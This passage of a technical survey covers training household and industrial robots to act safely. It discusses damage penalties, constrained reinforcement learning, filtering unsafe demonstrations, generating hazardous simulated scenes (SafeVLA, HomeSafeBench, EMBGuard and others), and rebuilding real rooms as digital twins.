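A second rule requires the jar to stay within 30 degrees of upright and off the floor. For containers that carry liquid, the limit is 15 degrees, and losing more than 15% of the liquid counts as a spill. All these checks use the simulator's measurements, not a language model's output.

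A formal rule can still miss unsafe events. Once the jar has closed, the automaton stays in the released state, so the rule remains satisfied even if the robot lifts the jar and the lid then swings open in mid-air. Peng and colleagues caution that a safe verdict means only that the robot broke none of the encoded rules.

Order rules also complicate training. An open jar in the air is a violation if the robot never closed it, but not if the robot closed it earlier, although the two scenes look identical. A training algorithm therefore needs the automaton's state as well as the scene's. The violation state is also permanent, so the label stays at 1 after the first mistake. If a team applied that label as a penalty at every step, an early mistake would lead to a far larger total penalty than a late one. Peng and colleagues propose using their monitor's labels as training penalties but have so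 far used them only to test policies and select demonstrations.

### Training under a limit

Once each step has a cost, the training algorithm needs a way to weigh it against the reward. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the cost, and d is the limit. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less. E is the average over many rollouts. With DamageSim, the cost is the health lost at each step and d is a damage budget.

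Training algorithms usually handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which works as a price on cost. The policy learns to maximise

E[Σ γ^t (r_t − λ c_t)]

and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η sets how quickly λ, the penalty per point of damage, changes. In an invented example, the budget is 5 points of health, λ is 0.1 and η is 0.01. If rollouts lose 25 points on average, λ rises to 0.1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.3. A rollout that earns a reward of 10 for delivering the glass but does 30 points of damage now scores 10 − 9 = 1, down from 10 − 3 = 7. If average damage stays above 5, λ keeps rising until careless deliveries are no longer worthwhile. When the average drops below 5, λ falls.

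SafeVLA, the safety-trained VLA that SafeDojo's method was compared with, uses such a multiplier, and SafeDojo's adjustable weight is another. Tayal and Nambi object that the multiplier tends to swing back and forth during training and that the results depend heavily on its settings. They also point out that the limit applies only to an average. Suppose 95 out of 100 rollouts cause no damage and the other five each destroy an object completely. The average loss is 5 points, so the policy exactly meets the budget from the example. Nobody would accept that policy if one of the objects were a person's hand, but a limit on the average would allow it.

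### A fixed penalty

Balaji and colleagues show how DamageSim fits the constrained formulation, but their own experiments use a simpler method. They subtract the damage from the reward with a fixed weight w:

reward = task reward − w × damage

This amounts to a fixed Lagrange multiplier. It is easy to program and doesn't oscillate, but somebody has to guess w. In the invented example, a weight of 0.1 makes the careless delivery worth 7, so a policy that knows no better route will keep damaging things. A weight of 0.5 makes the delivery worth −5, so a policy that hasn't yet found a careful route earns more by standing still. A team that instead sets a limit on damage can let training find the weight.

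The penalty worked well in two of the three simulated tasks that Balaji and colleagues tried. In one, the robot had to place a plate on a counter. With only a task reward, which grew as the plate got closer to its target, the robot learned to drop the plate because dropping it was the fastest way to close the distance. Almost none of those rollouts were safe, compared with more than 80% when training included a damage penalty of weight 2.

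In another, the robot had to move a cup of water. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe. It finished the task every time, but safely in only 20% of rollouts. After another 30,000 training steps with the damage penalty, plus a large extra penalty if any object's health reached zero, it finished the task safely in 100% of rollouts.

That result is weaker evidence of learned caution than it seems. The policy's only inputs were the positions and orientations of the gripper and the cup, so it can't have learned to respond to the location of a laptop or other electronics that the water could ruin. It probably learned a path that was safe in the layouts it practised, and it couldn't detect a laptop moved onto that path.

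The smallest gain came in a task where the robot had to put a cereal box on a shelf of fragile objects. The researchers left the original policy unchanged and trained a second network to choose the numbers, normally random, from which the policy generates each movement. Safe success rose from 13% to 33%. This technique can only pick among movements the policy can already produce, which may explain the small gain.

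### Leaving out unsafe demonstrations

Imitation learning has no reward to subtract a penalty from, so engineers can control which demonstrations the policy copies. Balaji and colleagues collected 60 to 90 demonstrations for each of five tasks, half of them from operators who saw live health bars while steering the simulated arm. The bars showed damage the operator might otherwise have missed, such as a wine bottle falling behind the furniture.

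They also tested two filters on the full set of demonstrations. The first removed a whole demonstration if any object's health fell below 95. The second removed only the moments that led to damage within the next eight steps. The second filter keeps more data, but it can miss a mistake that causes damage later, such as leaving a glass on the edge of a shelf, where it eventually falls.

Without a filter, the countertop-wiping policy finished the task every time, but safely in only 35% of rollouts. The main danger in this task is the robot pressing hard enough to damage its own arm. In all five tasks, policies trained with health bars or filters finished safely more often, and they completed the tasks almost as often as policies trained without them. In the cereal-box task, the filtered policy more often steered the box towards the side of the shelf without fragile objects, while the unfiltered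 policy kept pushing towards them.

Filtering needs no trial and error and no weight for the damage, but the team still has to choose a cut-off that leaves enough good demonstrations. A filtered policy can only copy the better demonstrations, whereas a penalty can teach a policy something that none of its demonstrations contain. Balaji and colleagues later ran filtered policies on a real arm, which has no health score.

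### One safety label per rollout

All the signals so far, apart from the graded one that Tayal and Nambi tested, need a simulator that reports contacts, temperatures or the state of a lid. A camera recording contains none of these directly. Tayal and Nambi start from much less, namely a yes/no answer to whether anything unsafe happened during a rollout, and work out a danger estimate for every frame:

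1. They record rollouts and label each as safe or unsafe.
2. A vision-language model rates every frame on several questions. For a mobile robot, these cover how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards one, whether it is touching one, how well the camera can see it, and how much room is left to manoeuvre.
3. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a severity score from 0 to 19.
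4. A simple statistical model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, converts severity into a safety margin, −(a × severity + b). A positive margin means safe and a negative one means unsafe.

They fit a and b by giving every frame the label of its whole rollout. This is crude, because the harmless first seconds of a rollout that ended in a crash also count as unsafe. But the fit can still separate harmless frames from dangerous ones, because harmless frames also appear in safe rollouts, while frames with an obstacle right in front of the camera appear mostly in unsafe ones. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = −4, a frame with severity 4 has a margin of 2, and a frame with severity 12 has a margin of −2.

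The method then trains a second network, a safety critic, to estimate the worst margin the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as it can, rather than a sum of costs. A glass sliding towards the edge of the table may have a positive margin now, but if the robot can no longer save it, the critic's estimate should be negative.

The critic's safety estimate determines what the policy learns from at each moment. Where the estimate is comfortably positive, the policy learns only from the task reward. Everywhere else, it learns only to raise the estimate. A multiplier adjusts how strongly it does so, but has no effect on the safe moments, so it doesn't make the robot overly cautious there. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but applied an ordinary penalty at every moment, safe success for the wheeled robot fell from 54% to 33%, and the cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80.

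In five simulated environments, Tayal and Nambi's method had a safe success rate 9 to 20 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, with safety costs 21% to 74% lower. Its best safe success rate was only 68%. Its danger estimates depend on a capable vision-language model, as models smaller than 8 billion parameters gave unreliable ratings on rare, dangerous frames. Since the method estimates danger from images, it could in principle use recordings of a real robot, but they have not yet tried it on one.

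### Counting violations only when the robot acts

Whatever signal a team trains on, it has to check the result in a way that inaction can't distort. Peng and colleagues count a robot as engaged from the moment any part of its arm touches an object that matters for the task. The overall violation rate is then a product:

violation rate = engagement rate × violation rate once engaged

For π0.5, fine-tuning moved this product from 41% × 54% to 84% × 21%.

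Some of the fall from 54% to 21% could come from easier tasks. In one of the six task groups, where the robot picks an object out of crowded tableware, no policy ever broke a rule. Fine-tuning raised π0.5's engagement in that group from 30 rollouts to 145, which pulls the average violation rate down. Without that group, the violation rate once engaged still falls from 61% to 29%, so the easier tasks don't explain the whole improvement.

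The overall violation rate can rise even when the robot becomes more careful. Fine-tuning an older model, π0, lowered its violation rate once engaged from 30% to 25%, but raised the overall rate from 17% to 24% because the robot acted in nearly every rollout instead of about half of them. A team comparing training methods needs the rate once engaged. A team deciding whether to switch the robot on also needs the overall rate, because an owner would see more accidents despite the added caution.

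Because the monitor checks every step, it also shows when the first mistake happens. Policies without fine-tuning typically broke a rule almost as soon as they touched something. In tasks where the robot takes apart a stack of objects, the fine-tuned π0.5 typically made its first mistake about a quarter of the way through the time left after first contact. A filter or penalty aimed at the first touch would miss most of its remaining errors.

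Peng and colleagues tried two ways of reducing those errors. In the first, they wrote the safety rule into the instruction during both training and testing. On the jar tasks, adding a plain-language rule raised the safe share of π0.5's engaged rollouts from 61% to 74%. On the stacking tasks, it lowered that share from 70% to 62%.

In the second, they trained π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task in two groups of tasks. With the crowded tableware, which never produced violations, more demonstrations mainly helped the robot finish. In the other group, the robot had to clear an obstacle, open a drawer, put an object inside and close the drawer without knocking anything over. Fine-tuning made it engage more and break fewer rules once engaged, but safe success stayed near zero at every number of demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations per task, the robot engaged in 104 of 105 rollouts,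 broke a rule in 31 and never finished the task. Peng and colleagues suspect that such tasks need demonstrations of near-failures and recoveries.

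## Generating dangerous scenes in large numbers

A robot can learn from a safety signal only in scenes where something can go wrong. It also needs many such scenes, because a policy trained in a single kitchen can memorise where the laptop is. A small team can build a few dozen kitchens by hand, but it needs a program to assemble thousands. In procedural generation, the program makes random choices within fixed rules. Other systems use a language model to generate the scene.

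### Building homes by rule

A procedural generator for the kitchen robot would go through five steps:

1. It picks a set of rooms, divides the floor among them and cuts doorways so that the robot can reach each one.
2. It chooses furniture that suits each room and finds a spot for every piece, trying again if two pieces overlap.
3. It spreads smaller objects over the surfaces and varies the colours and the lighting.
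4. It adds the hazard, for example by opening a laptop on the table or switching on the hob.
5. It checks that the objects stay in place, that the robot can reach its target, and that the robot has at least one safe way to finish the job.

ProcTHOR (2022), an extension of AI2-THOR, automates the first three steps. Projects handle the last two in different ways, and much of the difficulty is in those two steps.

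*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows how often the fourth step fails. The benchmark tests agents that tour a virtual home and report its dangers. It covers fire (paper next to a lit stove), electric shock (an appliance in the sink), falling objects (a coffee pot on the edge of a fridge), trips (a banana in the hallway) and child safety (a kitchen knife on a TV stand). Annotators marked 136 places in 12 rooms where an object could become dangerous, and labelled 367 objects by the harm they could do. A program then matched places with objects to produce 3,042 scenes with one hazard each. A vision-language model examined ten views of every scene and kept only the 580 (19%) in which the hazard was both visible and convincing.

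A reviewer checked 116 of the scenes that passed and found no errors. The reviewer did not check the rejected scenes, so the filter may also have removed real hazards that the model had trouble detecting.

A large set of generated scenes can have little variety. Yao and colleagues combined single hazards into 1,000 test tasks with one to five hazards each, but all 1,000 take place in four rooms of one virtual home. Training on generated scenes still improved results in new rooms. The researchers trained a small vision-language model on inspections of the other eight rooms and tested it in these four. Its F1 score, which falls if the model misses hazards or reports false ones, rose from 18.7% to 45.3%. The best commercial model scored 34.7%, and a person scored 98% on a sample of the tasks.

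Matching lists also lets researchers change the danger without changing the movement. *HazardArena* builds its 51 scenarios from a few movement templates, such as pouring or inserting, and swaps the objects. The same insertion can end in a harmless slot or an electrical socket. If a robot holds back only at the socket, the difficulty of the movement can't be the reason.

### SafeVLA's 150,000 houses

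In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used generated homes on a much larger scale. They built an environment called Safety-CHORES in the AI2-THOR simulator, using 150,000 houses from ProcTHOR and drawing on Objaverse, a library of about 800,000 3D models. In it, a mobile robot with an arm has to go to a named object, pick up an object in front of it, or find an object somewhere in the house and pick it up. They kept one house for testing for every ten used in training.

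The environment covers five kinds of dangerous situation that Zhang and colleagues treat as common in cluttered houses. They wrote a detection rule for each one.

| Danger | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a spot where it can reach little of the surrounding floor |
| Blind spot | The robot hits something that its cameras saw earlier but no longer see |
| Fragile collection | The robot disturbs an object in a dense cluster of movable objects |
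| Critical point | The robot disturbs an object that a light push would have shifted |
| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches an object on a fixed list, which includes gas canisters and handsaws |

The critical-point rule detects unstable objects without any annotation. The simulator gives every object a tiny push, runs the physics for a moment, records which objects moved, and puts everything back. This can identify a knife balanced on the edge of a table, for example. The fragile-collection rule measures how tightly objects are packed together without checking whether they would break, so a pile of cushions could trigger it. The equipment rule checks only whether an object is on the list, so touching a cold grill counts the same as touching a hot one.

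Each detection adds a cost of 1, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of that cost during training. Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting policy on the task reward alone. The table shows the average cost per rollout.

| Task | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 12.356 | 1.854 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
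| Pick up an object | 7.076 | 0.372 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and fetch an object | 43.364 | 8.084 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The paper's headline result is an 83.58% reduction in cost, which matches the drop in the three tasks' combined cost from 62.796 to 10.310. Fetching, the hardest task, accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total, so it dominates the result. The separate reductions are 85%, 95% and 81%, which average 87%, so the headline figure doesn't exaggerate the improvement. But it doesn't show that the robot still incurs a cost of about eight in an average fetching run.

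In a breakdown by type of danger, corners and blind spots account for 11.5 of FLaRe's average cost of 12.0 and for nearly all of SafeVLA's improvement. The robot mostly learned to stop bumping into walls and furniture, and to stop repeating the collision when stuck. That is useful, but only a small part of what a household robot needs to know about danger. Contact with dangerous equipment was rare under both methods, at about 2 violations per 100 rollouts for FLaRe and 6.5 for SafeVLA. The difference may be chance, but these numbers are no evidence that SafeVLA avoids dangerous equipment better than FLaRe.

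To test whether the varied houses mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training in plain one-room scenes without the five kinds of danger. The resulting policy had a navigation cost of 5.01, nearly three times that of the full version, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. They conclude that rich, dangerous scenes are indispensable. But because the plain scenes had only one room, the robot also never practised passing through doorways or searching a house, which could explain some of the extra collisions. A fairer test would keep the multi-room houses and remove only the dangers.

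Another test kept the simulator and changed how the houses looked. The researchers altered the colours of walls, floors, ceilings, doors and windows, then the lighting, then the materials of objects, and finally all three together. These are the average costs:

| Task | Unchanged | Colour | Light | Material | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 1.854 | 3.095 | 2.490 | 2.983 | 3.212 |
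| Pick up an object | 0.372 | 1.816 | 0.687 | 0.638 | 0.406 |
| Find and fetch an object | 8.084 | 15.337 | 8.516 | 8.244 | 12.496 |

Zhang and colleagues consider the effect limited, and every cost in the table is still far below FLaRe's cost in unchanged houses. But new colours alone raised the navigation cost by two-thirds, nearly doubled the fetching cost and multiplied the pick-up cost by almost five. New colours don't make a house more dangerous, so part of the robot's caution depended on how the training houses looked. The pick-up cost was lower with all three changes than with colour alone, which suggests that a few bad rollouts can shift these averages. The fetching baseline is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 8.084 in one place and 8.984 in another.

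On DivScene, a set of 81 scene types that includes new kinds of building such as shops and hospitals, SafeVLA's average cost was 1.0 against 10.5 for FLaRe, with similar success rates. In another test, GPT-4 read records of unsafe behaviour and proposed five more kinds of violation, such as getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's cost on these was 0.53 against 11.14, but this result is less persuasive because the original rules already flagged at least 95% of the violations in each new category. Apart from a pick-up demonstration on a physical robot, all of this evidence comes from simulation.

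### Using a language model to write the hazards

A detection rule covers only what its authors thought of. A language model's training text describes far more household accidents than a few annotators can list, so several projects use language models to write hazards. In the full process, the model writes a scenario for a given category of risk. A program then finds or generates 3D models of the objects, arranges them in a room and simulates the physics to check whether the arrangement is stable. Many hazard projects produce only the text, or pictures made from it.

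*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes an image of a scene and a proposed action, such as "water the plant", and classifies the action as risky or not. Its seven risk categories are fire, electricity, slips and falls, cuts, crushing, contamination, and toxic chemicals. They come from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and injuries and a US consumer-safety database of injuries treated in hospitals.

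Experts then described 24 ways these injuries happen, such as water reaching a live electrical part, and wrote five to ten example scenarios for each. GPT-5.1 expanded the examples to 2,400 scenarios, which people checked. Its instructions required each scene to be harmless until the robot acts. A metal spoon in a toaster, for instance, is dangerous only when somebody presses the lever.

Next, GPT-5.1 turned each scenario into a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them, such as "power strip, beneath, plant pot". Editing the graph or the action gives matched versions of the same situation. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the strip is safe, and so is watering the plant when there is no strip. Google's image generator then drew each version, and GPT-5.1 discarded pictures that left out the dangerous relation. This produced 15,100 image-action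 pairs from 8,700 images. The images can train a model to give warnings, but a robot can't practise in them because it can't move around or spill anything.

The warnings carried over poorly to real scenes. The larger EMBGuard model judged 71.2% of unseen generated images correctly, but only 54.3% of 329 real photographs. Calling every photograph risky would have scored 54.4%, because 179 of them showed a risky situation. People judged about 86% of a sample of the photographs correctly. Choi and colleagues point out that models which do well on the generated images also tend to do well on the photographs. The generated images are therefore useful for ranking models, but a high score on them doesn't show that a model is reliable in a real kitchen.

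The project took its categories from injury databases, but the mix of scenarios doesn't follow real injury rates. Slips, trips and falls make up only 33 of the 359 risky cases (9%) in the held-out generated set, although falls are the leading cause of emergency-department visits for injury in the United States. Cuts make up 25%. A team training on these scenes would need to reweight them before using an overall score to measure how much harm the robot would avoid.

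### From pictures to rooms a robot can enter

*SafeMind* (2025) uses a similar method, with a prompt that takes a room and a hazard type and returns a scene description, an unsafe instruction and prompts for an image generator. A policy needs more than an image to practise in. The survey *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026) lists what a simulator requires from a generated scene besides shape and appearance: what each object is, how a robot can use it, a physically valid arrangement, and the data that the simulator reads while it runs. The kind of damage model described in the previous section would add to this list, since a generated wineglass needs a breaking threshold before the robot can learn not to squeeze it.

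General-purpose generators now produce such rooms. *SAGE* (2026) starts from a task, such as picking up a bowl, and uses an AI agent to call separate generators for the layout and the objects. Other components rate whether the scene makes sense, looks realistic and stays stable, and the agent revises it until it passes. *EmbodiedSmith* (2026) divides the room into functional zones, then retrieves or generates the objects and uses physics checks to settle the layout. Both are meant for teaching robots useful skills, so they generate ordinary scenes.

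Systems that put hazards into 3D scenes mostly start from existing rooms. *IS-Bench* (2025) used GPT-4o to derive safety principles for the household scenes of BEHAVIOR-1K, then added hazards to the tasks there. GPT-4o also translated each principle into a formal condition that the simulator can check and specified the event that triggers the check. This produced 161 scenarios with 388 risks. *AgentSGEN* (2025) uses one language-model agent to plan changes to a 3D room and another to make them, repeating both steps until the furniture blocks an emergency exit. Its scenes are meant for construction-safety software, which only has to recognise blocked exits, not clear them.

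*LIBERO-Safety* (2026), from Tsinghua University, comes closer to producing dangerous scenes in large numbers for robot arms. It generates table-top scenes procedurally, with random variation in each, and supplies 19,700 collision-free demonstrations. For now, language models generate thousands of hazards as text and images, but the 3D versions they help build number in the hundreds.

### Strange homes and missing dangers

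Random placement can produce unrealistic homes. SAGE criticizes rule-based systems for producing physically invalid scenes, but physically valid scenes can also be implausible. In demonstration videos on the *SafeVLA* project page, a robot runs into a harpoon at the end of a path, drags a pitchfork through the house and knocks a mailbox off a rack. These objects probably do little harm to collision training, because a robot has to steer around a harpoon just as it would a floor lamp. They matter more if the robot is supposed to learn to recognize danger, because practice with harpoons won't teach it to notice a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the hob.

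A more serious problem is that a list of hazards may be incomplete. HomeSafeBench covers child safety and EMBGuard covers contamination, while SafeVLA's five rules cover neither. Choi and colleagues left out collisions because they consider avoiding them the job of the robot's policy, yet collisions account for most of the safety cost in SafeVLA's tests. Injury databases also contain little about hazards such as a gripper that fails to release or an arm that moves when a camera is blocked, because they record how people get hurt in homes with few robots or none.

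*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) proposes starting from an engineer's analysis of one robot and its workplace. The team builds a virtual copy of the workplace and adds a fault, such as a blocked sensor or a broken cooling system. A program then generates thousands of versions with different lighting, camera angles and human postures, and labels each one automatically. This method covers faults in the robot itself, which scene generators usually ignore, but it relies on engineers to think of the fault. Adversarial search, which looks for scenes that make a given policy fail, depends less on engineers anticipating what could go wrong.

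### Scenes with no safe solution

A generator can also produce a task that no robot could complete safely, for instance by putting the open laptop across the only route to the table. Training in that scene can only teach the robot to stand still or to damage the laptop, and it may then do the same in kitchens where it could have walked around the laptop.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) deals with AI agents that operate computers, but its criteria for choosing tasks to add hazards to would work for robots too. A program must be able to verify success, and a stable, safe way to finish the task must remain. The task must not depend on the hazardous item, and the hazard must not block anything the agent needs. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) pairs each of its six kinds of kitchen hazard with an action that removes it, and expects the agent to deal with every hazard before continuing the chore.

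Some unsolvable tasks are worth including if they are labeled correctly, because people will ask robots to do impossible or harmful things. Zhang and colleagues tested their policy, SafeVLA, on goals it had almost no chance of reaching. It usually looked around for a while and then stopped, so its cost was 2.20, while FLaRe kept colliding with things and had an average cost of 71.68.

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has three kinds of task. Ten of its 23 tasks contain a hazard that the robot can deal with, such as a power strip that it should move before watering a plant, and refusing one of these counts as a failure. Eight are versions without a hazard, which show whether a robot is cautious even when nothing is dangerous. In the remaining five, such as cutting a battery with a knife, the goal itself is unsafe and the robot should refuse.

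A recording of a safe solution is the surest evidence that a scene has one. Each collision-free demonstration in LIBERO-Safety shows that its scene can be completed without a collision, though not that every other hazard is avoidable. A team could test any generated scene by running a motion planner in it and keeping the scene only if the planner finishes safely. But a planner can fail in a scene that has a safe solution, so this test would throw out some of the hardest scenes that a robot could learn from.

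## Rebuilding a real home or factory in simulation

A robot trained in thousands of generated houses still hasn't seen the kitchen where it will work. Engineers can copy that kitchen into the simulator and train the robot among its worktops, cupboards and doorways. They call the copy a digital twin, and building it real-to-sim reconstruction. The copy has to look right to the robot's cameras and respond realistically when the robot touches something. Recent systems reproduce appearance much better than physical behaviour, which is a problem for safety training because most harm comes from contact.

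### From a phone video to solid objects

Rebuilding a space in simulation starts with a scan. In *Splat2Act*, Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues (2026) copied 101 indoor spaces on a university campus by walking through each one with an iPhone, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. The typical space had about 105 square metres of floor that a robot could reach. Smaller scenes take less time, and *TwinRL* (2026) reports rebuilding one from smartphone video in ten minutes.

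You can't tell how big things are from an ordinary video, since a doll's house filmed from close up looks like a real house. In *Agentic RSR*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) solve this by filming the room together with the robot, whose dimensions they know from its design file. If the robot's 50-centimetre forearm is 2 units long in the reconstruction, a metre is 4 units, so the software divides every distance by 4 to get metres.

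Most of these systems reproduce the room's appearance with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge cloud of soft blobs, each with a position, size, direction of stretch, colour and opacity. To draw the room from a given viewpoint, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back. To fit the blobs to the real room, it starts with a rough cloud, draws the views that the phone recorded and adjusts the blobs until the drawn views match the real pictures. The resulting images can look almost photographic.

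The blobs have no surface, so a simulated arm would pass through the worktop. Ye and colleagues extract a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, from the same cloud. The robot's cameras show the blobs, while its arm and wheels collide with the mesh. If the mesh is 2 centimetres out, the robot hits the edge of the worktop 2 centimetres from where it sees it.

A raw mesh also joins the mug to the table. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, separate them and fill in the physics in these steps:

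1. A vision-language model lists the objects in a video frame, and another model outlines one of them.
2. The software cuts that object out, fills the hole with plausible background, and repeats this until no loose objects remain.
3. A generator turns each cut-out into a complete 3D model, and the software fits the model to the object's position in the room.
4. A separate module finds parts that move, such as drawers and cabinet doors, and gives them joints.
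5. Another program approximates each object with simple solid shapes, so that the simulator can compute collisions quickly.
6. The vision-language model estimates each object's mass and friction.
7. A physics engine pushes overlapping objects apart and lets the scene settle.

The process takes about five minutes per object. Another three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised shape accuracy from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the generator has to fill in any side the camera didn't see, so a mug with a crack facing the wall is modeled without the crack.

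### Fitting friction and mass to measured motion

A better way to set physical values is system identification, which adjusts the simulator's parameters until simulated motion matches measured motion. Suppose a cup slides off along the worktop at 0.8 metres per second and stops after 16 centimetres. On a level surface, the stopping distance is

distance = speed² / (2 × μ × g)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.4, the simulated cup stops after 8 centimetres, and with μ = 0.1 it slides 33. With μ = 0.2 it stops after 16, as the real one did. In practice, the software compares the whole path and picks the value with the smallest total error:

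error(μ) = Σ (simulated position at time t − measured position at time t)²

With the wrong friction value, the robot could learn something dangerous. If the simulator sets μ to 0.4, a policy can knock the cup towards a laptop 12 centimetres away without being penalised, because the simulated cup stops short. The real cup would hit the laptop. The speed measurement also has to be accurate. Reading 0.85 metres per second instead of 0.8 would raise the estimate of μ from about 0.20 to 0.23.

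Mass doesn't appear in the formula, so a sliding cup can't show how heavy it is. That takes a push from something whose force the simulator can work out. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-REX*, have a robot push an object, replay the same commands in simulation and adjust the object's mass until the two paths agree. They started from a vision-language model's guesses, which were 1.4 to 5 times too heavy. These are four of their six objects:

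| Object | Guess from images | Fitted from pushes | True mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letter U | 500 g | 110 g | 125 g |
| Lego | 300 g | 53 g | 59 g |
| Cookie | 500 g | 200 g | 210 g |
| Ketchup | 1,000 g | 667 g | 726 g |

All six fitted masses were within 12% of the true values. Lou and colleagues also printed three objects with the same shape but different fillings, weighing 82, 125 and 218 grams, and trained a grasping policy for each. Each policy succeeded in 75% to 95% of grasps on its own object and 15% to 40% on the others. It let objects heavier than its own slip and gripped lighter ones so hard that they bounced away. A camera cannot tell these three objects apart, though newer models may be better at guessing weights from pictures.

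A wrong mass can also cause damage. The D-REX policy sets its grip force in proportion to the object's weight, so the 500-gram guess would make it squeeze the letter U four times as hard as necessary. The same mistake would probably break a wineglass. SimFoundry also gets its masses from a vision-language model, so a team that trains for gentle handling should weigh the fragile objects or have the robot push them to estimate their mass.

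The simulated arm also has to be fitted to the real one. *REALM* (2025) adjusts 14 values for a seven-jointed arm, the friction and armature (the extra inertia from the motor's spinning parts) of each joint. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fits the motor delay and gets the simulated joints to within 2 degrees of the real ones on average. A 2-degree error at the shoulder of an arm reaching 80 centimetres moves the gripper almost 3 centimetres. Aljalbout and colleagues add that parts wear, warm up and loosen, and that a mobile robot's motors weaken when its battery voltage drops, so an engineer has to repeat the fitting from time to time.

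### Adding hazards that a scan can't record

These systems don't add hazards to their copies, but *Splat2Act* can already do most of what that would require. It searches the mesh for flat surfaces at a usable height, checks that the robot can reach them, and places objects there. Ye and colleagues used it to place items such as pill bottles and tins of soup. A safety team could place an open laptop or a knife the same way and attach the kind of health score or rule that DamageSim and ManiGuard use.

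The team would also have to add much of the danger that was already in the room, because a scan records how things look. Several common household hazards leave little or no visible trace:

| Hazard | Why a scan can miss it | How a team could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Many hobs look the same hot and cold | A thermal camera, or the appliance's own status signal |
| Live current | A live cable looks like a dead one | The wiring plan, or a question to the resident |
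| Wetness | Clear water barely changes the look of a tiled floor | A moisture check, or random wet patches near sinks |
| Load limits | The wall hides the screws that hold up a shelf | The manufacturer's rating, with a margin |
| Sharpness | The mesh of a blade is thicker than its edge | A label for each type of object |

Besides the physical effect, the simulation needs a cue that the robot can sense. A Gaussian splat shows the hob as it looked when it was scanned. If the simulator sets the hob to 200 °C but the picture stays the same, a policy that relies on cameras can't tell a hot hob from a cold one. It can learn to avoid the hob at all times, which may stop it from cooking, or it can learn to ignore the heat. If the real hob has a warning light, the team has to make it light up in the copy. If there is no visible cue, the real robot needs another sensor, and the simulated robot has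 to train with the same one.

A reconstruction can also remove a hazard. *Agentic RSR* uses an AI agent to sort the surfaces into scenery, fixed obstacles and movable objects, and describes the result as "reviewable physical hypotheses". If the agent classed a dangling charging cable as scenery, the simulated arm could pass through it without penalty. A person should therefore check these labels before safety training starts, especially for thin, soft and transparent things.

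### Training in the copy and returning to the room

Ye and colleagues offer the most useful before-and-after comparison. They trained π0.5 to pick up objects with a Stretch 3, a small mobile robot with one arm. A scripted program that knew every object's exact position generated about 60 successful demonstrations per hour on a single GPU. Some demonstrations used hundreds of public 3D models, either in one office or across all 101 spaces. Others used models of the user's own objects in the room where the robot would work. The table shows how often each policy picked up the user's objects in simulation.

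| Training | Office (40 tasks) | Conference room (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original π0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Public objects in all 101 spaces | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| The user's objects in the test room | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| All 101 spaces, then the user's objects in the test room | 47.5% | 51.4% |
| Public objects in the office, then the user's objects in the test room | 62.5% | 37.1% |

The rise from 0% to 62.5% exaggerates the benefit of copying the office, because the original π0.5 had never controlled this type of robot and would probably have failed anywhere. Compared with the policy trained across all 101 spaces, which is a fairer baseline, training for the room and its objects added as much as 25 percentage points in the office and 11 in the conference room.

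The researchers then tried two of the policies on a real robot in the office, with three attempts at each of 12 tasks. The better one succeeded in 23 of 36 attempts (63.9%), against 8 of 12 (66.7%) for the same tasks in simulation. The rates were close partly because errors cancelled out. The real arm placed its gripper less precisely than the simulated one, but its rubber fingertips bent and gripped better, so imperfect grasps still worked. The imprecision hardly matters when picking up a tin of soup, but a robot that has to reach past a candle can't rely on soft fingertips to make up for it.

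SimFoundry's comparison avoids the problem of an unfamiliar robot. Ranawaka and colleagues started with a version of π0.5 already trained on the type of arm they used, then trained it further on simulated demonstrations from a reconstructed scene. Success on 13 real tasks rose from 28% to 46%. Success stayed at 26% on seven real tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover.

*Agentic RSR* uses AI agents for most of the steps from video to hardware. One agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, edits a 3D scene over several rounds, and a separate program compares the scene with four frames of the video. The program accepts the scene when the average depth error is below 15 centimetres and the colours are close enough, with looser limits for each single view. All 18 test scenes passed, with an average depth error of about 8 centimetres. That error is probably too large for training a robot to stop a few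 centimetres from a person's hand, although some of it may lie in the background. The comparison depths also come from the video reconstruction, so the program could miss a mistake there.

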